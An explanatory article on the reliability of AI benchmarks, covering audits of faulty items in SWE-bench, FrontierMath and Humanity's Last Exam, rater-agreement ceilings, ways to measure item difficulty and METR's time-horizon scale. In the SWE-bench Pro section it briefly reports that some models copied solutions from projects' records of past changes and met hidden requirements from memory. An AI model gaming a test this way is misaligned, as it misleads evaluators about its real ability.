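SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and its solution must pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from an earlier benchmark, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems for faults. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

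The auditors took the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified the faults they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task import a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One such task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

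The auditors examined only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for all of SWE-bench Verified. The 82 faulty tasks they found make up 16.4% of the test's 500, which is a minimum for the whole test. If the other 418 tasks were sound and nobody could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. The unaudited tasks may have faults too, and lax tests would occur mostly among tasks that models pass. Models also pass some tasks that should be nearly impossible, and OpenAI counted 31 that its model GPT-5.2 had solved. In one, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that the parameter came from its memory of a later release of the software. When prompted, GPT-5.2 and models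 from Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some of the original fixes, so models can meet a requirement from memory even when the description omits it.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and a public set of 731. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public set is broken, but this doesn't count any faulty tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

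An independent audit of every task gave a lower figure. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguities or over-strict tests. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI also counts tasks with overly lax tests as broken. Lax tests were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Excluding those tasks, OpenAI's two counts fall to 23% and 25%, close to the top of the independent range.

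If correct solutions failed on 23% to 25% of the tasks, the ceiling would be 75% to 77%. Yet the record on SWE-bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Lax tests cannot explain a score above that ceiling, because a perfect solution would pass them too. Some models must therefore be passing tasks whose descriptions leave out requirements. They may be good at guessing how a project's maintainers name things, which is arguably a useful skill. But Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

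### A full check of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version after reviewing all 350 problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In total, it corrected or removed 42% of the original set.

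This was far more than an earlier check had suggested. Mathematicians had given a random subsample a second review and found errors in only about 1 problem in 20, according to Epoch AI. A random sample avoids the selection problem of the SWE-bench Verified audit, but it cannot correct for errors that the reviewers overlook. If 42% of the problems were faulty all along, the second reviewers caught about one faulty problem in eight. The two reviews may have had different standards for what counts as an error. The earlier reviewers may also have had less time for each problem than solving it would have taken, and by 2026 AI models may have been able to do much of that checking. The 2026 review began with AI assistance. In a May notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, Epoch AI said that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these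 errors were real.

The old version's ceiling was probably higher than 58%, because some corrections may not have affected whether a correct answer earned credit. If "fatal" means that a correct answer would have failed, the ceiling was about two thirds.

### Why filters collect faulty items

Benchmark creators often make a test hard by discarding every item that current models can solve. Items with wrong answer keys nearly always remain, because the scoring software marks a model's correct answer as wrong.

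Suppose experts write 10,000 questions and 5% of the answer keys are wrong. If models match a wrong key 5% of the time, the filter keeps 475 of the 500 faulty questions. The number of sound questions it keeps depends on how good the models are.

| Sound questions the models solve | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,500 | 475 | 5% |
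| 50% | 4,750 | 475 | 9% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 475 | 20% |
| 90% | 950 | 475 | 33% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |

The authors are equally careful in every row. The faulty share rises only because better models remove more of the sound questions.

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 experts, and its organisers used a filter of this kind. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that a question with a short exact answer passed only if every model they tried got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one got it right. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed. If just 4% of the attempts had been faulty and all of those had passed, they would make up about 22% of the 13,000. This is only a rough illustration, since contributors could submit several versions of the same question.

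Experts then reviewed the surviving questions. This review could have removed the faulty ones, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers paid the public to report errors and recruited students to fully solve a sample of the questions.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Estimates of the error rate vary with the subject and with what counts as an error. In their final audit of 300 questions, Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the items (95% interval about 11% to 19%), after the question writers had a chance to respond. In a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to make an item disputed. Phan and colleagues defend the stricter count on the grounds that one reviewer sometimes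 knew of a decisive result, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

The research organisation FutureHouse audited the biology and chemistry questions and judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks. Like the 18%, the 29% covers only a few subjects, so it is not a rate for the whole exam.

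*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer key and its worked solution, several AI models attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 items unchanged. For items that looked repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, AI models suggested others, and the in-house experts settled on a final version, producing 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689, over a quarter of the exam, are labelled uncertain because the reviewers could not establish whether they were valid.

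The revised and uncertain items together make up 73% of the exam. That figure includes items in which only the worked solution was wrong, which does not affect the score, so it is not the exam's error rate either. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. In the table, "changed items" are those where the question or the answer key had to change.

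| Model | All items, original | All items, corrected | Changed items, original | Changed items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
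| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

If the models did equally well on the unchanged items both times, the share of changed items is the gain on all items divided by the gain on the changed items. This gives 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two, so about a quarter of the text-only questions needed a new key or new wording. If none of those questions originally gave credit for a correct answer, correct answers could earn at most about 75% on the original exam, or less if some of the uncertain items are also faulty.

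After the corrections, every model scored higher on the changed items than on the exam as a whole. The filter would produce this result, since many of these questions may have got into the exam because their answer keys were wrong, without being especially hard. But AI models also helped with the repairs, so some of the new keys may be biased towards answers models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues say the models' answers were only auxiliary evidence and experts made the decisions. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, though Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more than its competitors.

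### Ceilings set by disagreement among raters

Some tests have no answer key that an auditor could correct. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created the LMCA benchmark to measure how well models judge arguments in subjects such as philosophy and decision theory, where experts often dispute the conclusion but can still assess the reasoning. It contains 1,461 arguments against 560 stated positions. Experts rate the arguments using a detailed rubric, and a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Epoch AI reports that four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and that the benchmark's creators used their agreement to estimate a ceiling of around 85.

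In the standard model of such ratings, each rating is the sum of the argument's real quality and an error specific to the rater. Nobody can predict these errors, so even a judge who knew the real quality exactly would not correlate perfectly with the ratings. The highest correlation that judge could reach is the square root of the ratings' reliability, the share of their variance that reflects real quality. A ceiling of 0.85 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.72, so about 28% of the variance is error. A model that scores 80 would therefore be close to the ceiling, even though it looks 20 points short.

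The benchmark's creators could raise this ceiling by having more raters score each argument. There are 2,140 ratings for the 1,461 arguments, or about 1.5 each. Twice as many ratings would halve the error variance in the average ratings and raise the ceiling to about 0.92, if the raters' errors are independent.

The estimate of 0.85 is uncertain. An ordinary correlation of 0.85 measured on 50 items has a 95% interval from about 0.75 to 0.91, although having several raters for each argument should narrow it. Errors that the raters share also do not lower their agreement. If all the experts underrate a certain style of argument, they will still agree with each other, and a model with the same bias will score higher than one that judges the arguments correctly, just as a model gains by sharing an error with whoever wrote a wrong answer key.

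Rater agreement is likely to matter more as tests with short, checkable answers saturate. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends, among other options, tasks whose results are hard to grade. It suggests, for example, relying on institutions where people already judge each other's work, such as law reviews and scientific conferences.

### Correcting a test that is already in use

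Correcting the faulty items raises the true ceiling, but it also means that new scores can't be compared with old ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the original Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% on the corrected version. A reader comparing those two numbers would conclude that GPT-5.2 was better, although Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on both versions.

The maintainers can avoid such errors by scoring the old models again. If only the answer key has changed, they can regrade saved answers at almost no cost. If the wording has changed, they have to run the models again, which costs money and is impossible once a developer has withdrawn a model. For the second version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI re-scored a selection of notable models, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Their scores rose, but the rankings stayed broadly similar.

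The stable rankings are a reason to leave a faulty test uncorrected while scores are well below its ceiling. The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam also left the order of the seven models unchanged, except for breaking a tie. The distances between models changed more. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, because GPT-5.2 had lost more points to the faulty items. Correction therefore matters more for measuring how far apart two models are, or how close a model is to mastering the material. It becomes essential near the ceiling, where most of the remaining failures come from faulty items.

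A partial correction can introduce bias. If auditors examine only the items that models fail, they will fix the faults that wrongly lower scores but miss the items that accept wrong answers, so scores will rise too far. One round of review is also not always enough. SWE-bench Verified was a corrected version of an older test, and at least 82 of its 500 tasks were still faulty.

Phan and colleagues plan to keep the original exam and publish a separate version, HLE-Rolling, with regular corrections and new questions. They want researchers to be able to switch to it when models approach the ceiling of the original. To keep scores on the two versions comparable, they would need to test some of the same models on both and state the version next to every score. Researchers may have to switch early because, judging by the audits, models could reach the original's ceiling at a score of 75% to 85%.

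## What makes an item difficult, and for whom

Even after its maintainers have repaired every faulty item, a test may be too easy for the best models. To add harder items, the maintainers need a way to tell which items are harder. An item response curve includes a value for each item's difficulty, but that value has to be based on some measure. Researchers have used the effort people need to solve an item, the number of models that fail it, the number of steps or variables in the problem, and how heavily it relies on abilities such as logical reasoning. These measures often agree. Where they don't, items ordered from easy to hard for people may not be in that order for AI models.

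### Contest ratings and human effort

Human effort can mean the time an item takes, the training it requires or an expert's opinion of how hard it is. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the time skilled people need for a task. Epoch AI combined two sets of expert ratings to compare models on mathematics contests held in 2025. Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for contests, rates competitions on a 10-point scale. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates individual problems from the US and international olympiads (USAMO and IMO) from 5 to 50. Epoch AI used Chen's ratings to sort the olympiad problems into levels 7, 8 and 9. The easier problems came from the AIME, an American high-school contest.

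| Rating | Problems | Best results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME problems 1 to 13 | Several models above 95% at every rating |
| 6 | AIME problems 14 and 15 | 69% for GPT-5, which solved each problem at least once in four attempts |
| 7 | Olympiad problems Chen rates 5 to 15 | Models solved each problem at least once, but not every time |
| 8 | Olympiad problems Chen rates 20 to 35 | Developers reported solutions to all four problems |
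| 9 | Olympiad problems Chen rates 40 to 50 | No model solved either problem |

The models succeed less often as the rating rises, and the way they fail also changes. At ratings 6 and 7 they could solve the problems, but not reliably, and at rating 9 they solved none. Because two problems is a very small sample, Epoch AI added a third from the 2024 IMO and gave the public version of Google's Deep Think ten attempts at it, all of which failed.

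Three unsolved problems are still weak evidence about the whole level. If models could solve 63% of all problems rated 9, three chosen at random would all go unsolved about 5% of the time. The ten attempts show that Deep Think could not solve that one problem, but they provide little evidence about others with the same rating. Epoch AI acknowledges that its conclusion assumes the three problems are not very unusual. Deep Think also failed ten times on a 2024 problem rated 8, although a stronger experimental version had solved both of the 2025 IMO problems with that rating.

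The items that are harder for people can also differ from those that are harder for models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) note that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while the models they tested scored lower. They suggest that the older problems may have been in the models' training data. If so, the 2024 problems had become easier for models but not for people, and human ratings of difficulty would not have reflected the change.

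### Failure rates among models

A designer can avoid relying on people by taking difficulty from the models' own results. The simplest method counts how many models fail an item. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, give some failures more weight than others. Their method, Empirical Interaction Propagation, scores questions and models together:

difficulty of a question ∝ sum, over the models that failed it, of (model's competency ÷ number of questions the model failed)

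competency of a model ∝ sum, over the questions it solved, of (question's difficulty ÷ number of models that solved it)

The question scores and model scores depend on each other, so the calculation starts with equal scores and updates them in turn until they settle. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, inspired the approach. Each update also gives every question and model a small, equal share of the score, which ensures that the scores settle on a single solution.

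Suppose a strong model has a competency of 1 and fails 5,000 questions, while a weak one has a competency of 0.3 and fails 25,000. A failure by the strong model then adds 1/5,000 to a question's difficulty, about 17 times as much as the 0.3/25,000 added by a failure of the weak one.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 30 models from 2024 and 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. To check the difficulty scores, they asked 20 people, two of them authors and the rest students, to choose the harder question in each of 70 pairs. Both questions in a pair came from the same subject. The evaluators didn't see the models' results or each other's answers, and they could skip questions outside their knowledge. The method agreed with the majority's choice 90% of the time, compared with 62.9% for counting failures and between 50% and 53% for three versions of item response theory.

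The 90% agreement is based on only 70 pairs of questions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 95%. It measures agreement with the evaluators as a group, but the ten evaluators whose individual results Zhang and colleagues list agreed with the method only 63% of the time on average. The evaluators also judged which question looked harder, which may not be the one more people would get wrong.

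The comparison with the other methods is harder to interpret. When every model answers every question, the one-parameter item response model estimates a question's difficulty only from the number of models that failed it. It should therefore rank the questions in the same order as simple counting, yet the two methods scored 50% and 62.9%. Ties or problems with the fitting probably explain part of the gap. With only 30 models, thousands of questions have the same number of failures, and a method that breaks those ties has an advantage when the task is to pick the harder of two questions.

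Failure rates are a misleading measure of difficulty when models fail for other reasons. If an easy question has a wrong answer key, competent models fail it, and giving their failures more weight makes the question look even harder. Lucky guesses can also distort the results. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite despite its lower accuracy (20.2% against 30.5%), because it solved 5.5% of the hard questions and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite solved 2.4%. Blind guessing would score 10% on a ten-option test such as MMLU-Pro, one of the six benchmarks, so the difference between these two models may be due more to luck than to ability.

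### The size of a generated puzzle

A program can also generate items, with a number that controls their size. The designer can then produce as many new items as needed, and larger ones whenever models master the current sizes. A second program can check each answer by applying the rules, so the test doesn't need an answer key, which could contain errors. Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles of this kind.

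| Puzzle | Task | What sets the size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of coloured checkers by sliding and jumping | 2n checkers need at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take pairs of actors and agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Number of pairs |
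| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Number of blocks |

On small puzzles, reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, did no better than standard versions of the same models, and sometimes did worse. They did better on medium puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero for both kinds on large ones. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle and size. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their limit on output length. Even when given the solution algorithm, the models failed at about the same sizes.

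Size was a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. They therefore use size mainly to compare versions of the same puzzle.

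Even within one puzzle, larger versions partly test how long a model can go without a mistake. The following figures are based on the assumptions that a model is equally likely to get each move right, whatever the number of disks, and that one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
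| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 36% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so accuracy can collapse when a few disks are added, even though no single move is harder. But a model that solves 95% of five-disk puzzles should still solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles if its error rate stays constant. In Claude's written reasoning, solutions were almost never correct from eight disks on. Claude also made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks (before move 50) than with ten (after move 100). Something besides the number of moves must have changed as the puzzles grew.

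### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the reasoning models of early 2025 had a fundamental limit. Lawsen (2025) instead attributes their findings to the design of the test, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus.

The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs used a boat that holds three people, which makes them impossible to solve. Every model was bound to fail them, so those results don't measure ability. However, Claude had already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved.

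Lawsen also argues that the models were limited by how long their answers could be. At about ten tokens per move, twelve disks take roughly 41,000 tokens and thirteen take 82,000, more than the 64,000 the models could write. But Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, when the answer would still fit easily. The revised explanation is that models stop before reaching the limit. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This shows that some recorded failures were abbreviated answers, but not how many.

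Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, to separate knowing the method from writing out the moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The evidence is preliminary, since Lawsen could not afford enough trials for a proper statistical test. The models could also have remembered the program, which is a standard textbook exercise. Even so, the test shows that the effect of adding disks depends on the form of the answer, because a list of moves doubles in length with every disk, while a program for fifteen disks is no longer than one for five.

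The two sides agree more about the results than their titles suggest. If models know the method but cannot or will not carry out hundreds of steps, giving them the algorithm should make little difference, which is what Shojaee and colleagues found. The two sides still disagree, largely about whether long, exact execution counts as reasoning. The collapse matters to someone who wants a model to follow a long procedure without tools, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model could devise the procedure.

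Lawsen also finds a mismatch in Blocks World, where models are told to find the shortest solution but the checker accepts any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast on large cases, but finding a nearly shortest one is easy. A model that followed the instructions was therefore attempting a harder task than the one it was graded on.

### Rated demands on named abilities

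Puzzle size mixes the difficulty of each step with the number of steps. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate such features separately. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to "5+". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. They also record, as a separate percentage, how hard the item is to guess.

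In one example, a child leaves a marble in a basket, and someone moves it while she is away. A model is asked where she will look for it, and has to keep track of her false belief to answer. The question might rate 4 for modelling other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. Five people independently rated a sample and then settled on a shared rating for each item. GPT-4o's agreement with those shared ratings averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

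Agreement shows that people and GPT-4o read the rubrics similarly. A stricter check is whether the ratings predict which items a model will solve. For each of 15 models, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the ratings and the model's results. They compared it with a predictor that used numerical summaries of the words in each question, and with a Llama model they had trained to predict success from the full text. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen item the tested model solved a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen item it failed. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

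| Items to predict | Rated demands | Trained Llama | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings predict no better than the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but they do better on new ones. The result on new tasks is more useful to a test designer, because new items have no record of failures to learn from. On new benchmarks, the predictor still puts about one in four pairs in the wrong order. Its AUROC for OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute this partly to the benchmarks having too few items hard enough to challenge the best models.

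Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the same work, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure may be an AUROC rather than the share of correct predictions, since the AUROCs for these models on familiar tasks were 0.882 and 0.870. On new benchmarks they were 0.826 and 0.818.

The ratings also give each model an ability score, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, with an average accuracy of 62% on the items used. If the test repeated its 699 hardest items 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3. A change in the mix of items can look like a change in ability when only the average is available. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on some tests of "reasoning" and below 15% on others that demand more.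 Nature published the study on 1 April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* presents the difference in demands as the answer to contradictory claims about whether AI can reason. That difference may explain why results vary between tests, but it does not settle whether a failure to write out hundreds of moves is a failure of reasoning.

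Ratings on a single ability can still put items in the wrong order of difficulty. A sheet of a hundred simple sums requires no more quantitative reasoning than one sum, but a model that gets each sum right 99% of the time will get the whole sheet right only 37% of the time. The same model might do better on a single problem with a higher quantitative reasoning rating. The separate rating for length accounts for this, and the one for unusualness is meant to identify demanding items that a model has memorised.

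Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues say their scales do not saturate, because the levels have no upper limit in principle. But the ratings stop at "5+", and few items reach it. Ability scores above 5 depend on extending a fitted curve, which the researchers fix at zero success at level 20. They propose a second rubric to divide the top level further, but it will help only if someone also writes harder items.

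### Items that are hard only for the models that failed them

Designers often collect hard items by keeping the ones that current models fail. This method also collects faulty items, and it can make the test unfair to the models used for the selection. Suppose models A and B each solve 8,000 of 10,000 items. Both solve 7,000, each solves another 1,000 that the other fails, and neither solves the last 1,000. If the designer keeps only the 2,000 items that A fails, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores 50%, although they did equally well on the original 10,000.

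Some of the selected items may not be hard even for A. A model with a 90% chance of solving each item will fail about 1,000 of 10,000 on a single attempt. If the designer retests the model on those 1,000, it will solve about 900. Requiring three failures in a row would keep only about 10 items. Repeated attempts filter out these chance failures, but not the items A fails because of weaknesses that B doesn't have.

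Zhang and colleagues found that difficulty scores can depend heavily on which models are used to calculate them. When they used only large models, 58% of the questions came out as "overly easy". With only small or only medium-sized models, more than 30% came out as "impossible". Agreement with the human evaluators fell from 90% to between 38.6% and 64.3% when all the models were of similar size. Some of that fall may come from having fewer models, which produces more ties. But when they removed half of the 30 models at random, the new difficulty scores still correlated at 0.94 with the originals. Evidently, removing many models changes the scores little as long as the remaining ones still vary in size.

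A designer can therefore select items using models of different sizes and from different developers, then compare the results with those of models not used in the selection. Or the designer can instead choose items by features that do not depend on any model's failures, such as contest ratings or puzzle size. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the demand scales to pick smaller subsets of existing benchmarks. Such a subset can cover a planned range of demands, though the ratings still come from a model and may contain its errors.

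As problems get harder, people may no longer be able to label them. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, expect that people will eventually be unable to distinguish a difficult question from an ambiguous one. Their protocol has models write questions for each other. The model that writes a question must also answer it, and the protocol drops the question if another model can show that it is badly posed or that the writer's answer is wrong. This guards against impossible items like the larger River Crossing puzzles. A second model then answers the question, and the writer may accept that answer or point to a specific error. Other models judge the dispute, and people decide if the judges disagree.

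Marro and colleagues estimate each question's difficulty by fitting a one-parameter item response curve to the outcomes of the models' attempts to answer it. They treat difficulty as the sum of the strength of the model that wrote the question and an adjustment for the question itself, which allows for some models generally writing harder questions. Because every model both writes and answers questions, no single model's weaknesses determine which questions enter the test.

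Marro and colleagues tried the protocol on mathematics with eight models and found that the scores were stable and correlated with those from ordinary benchmarks. The difficulties still depend on which models take part. An error that all of them share would also go unnoticed, since an answer counts as correct when no critic can show it is wrong. Marro and colleagues accept this limit and recommend the method for fields such as mathematics and programming, where a person can check a specific alleged error without understanding the whole solution.

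## Measuring models on a scale that outlasts one test

A benchmark can report a model's position on a scale of difficulty instead of the percentage of items it answers correctly, just as a high-jump result is the height of the highest bar cleared. The ability scores of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues work this way. Such a scale has no fixed maximum, and testers can add harder items without making old results meaningless. Designers have tried to build such scales using levels of difficulty, the time people need for a task, and statistical links between separate benchmarks.

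### FrontierMath's tiers

The simplest version sorts items by difficulty and reports a score for each level. *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes one example, FrontierMath, for which more than 70 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems in tiers of increasing difficulty. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Tiers 1 to 3 contain about 300 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. A professional mathematician might work on the harder problems or pass them to an advanced postdoctoral researcher. Each answer is a single exact number of about 20 digits or more, so software can grade it and a lucky guess is almost impossible.

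When FrontierMath launched in late 2024, models solved about 2% of the problems, and people generally expected them not to exceed 5% for years. Within months they reached 10% to 25%. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, when the best score on its 50 problems was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That is two or three problems, so Tier 4 began with a floor effect, while the lower tiers could already rank the models.

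An average over all 350 problems would have hidden this. Suppose model A solves 207 of the 300 problems in the lower tiers (69%) and 3 of the 50 in Tier 4 (6%), while model B solves 183 (61%) and 27 (54%). Both average 60%, even though B does far better on Tier 4. Even a rise from 5% to 100% on Tier 4 would lift the average by less than 14 points, so a breakthrough on research-level problems could look like modest progress.

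QbitAI reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. This score and the earlier one come from different versions of the test, since Epoch AI had corrected Tier 4 and cut it to 43 problems in June. The corrections explain little of the rise, because even if errors had limited the highest possible score on the original set to about two thirds, a score of 5% would correspond to just 7.5% on a set without errors.

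Tiers postpone the ceiling, but each tier still has one, and ranking the tiers does not show how far apart they are. For the level above Tier 4, Epoch AI has collected mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, and whose solutions a program can check. It acknowledges that a simple accuracy score may not suit these problems. It also recommends optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster, where a model can surpass the human result and keep improving.

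### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, replaced levels with a continuous scale based on how long a task takes skilled people. They combined two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 shorter tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to complete each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI model. The task's human time is the geometric mean of their successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

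ln(P/(1 − P)) = A − B log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and A and B are numbers fitted for each model. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 4.6 at 99%. Each doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds by B. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way:

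50% horizon = 2^(A/B)

80% horizon = 2^((A − 1.39)/B)

If B is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is two hours, the model has a 65% chance of succeeding on one-hour tasks and a 35% chance on four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes the wide gap between these two horizons. On the same curve, the model's 99% horizon would be only about 36 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

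The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can vary between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

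Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### How the time horizon ran out of range

The scale has no upper limit, but the available tasks are limited in length. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and from 14 to 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

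| Model | With 170 tasks | With 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

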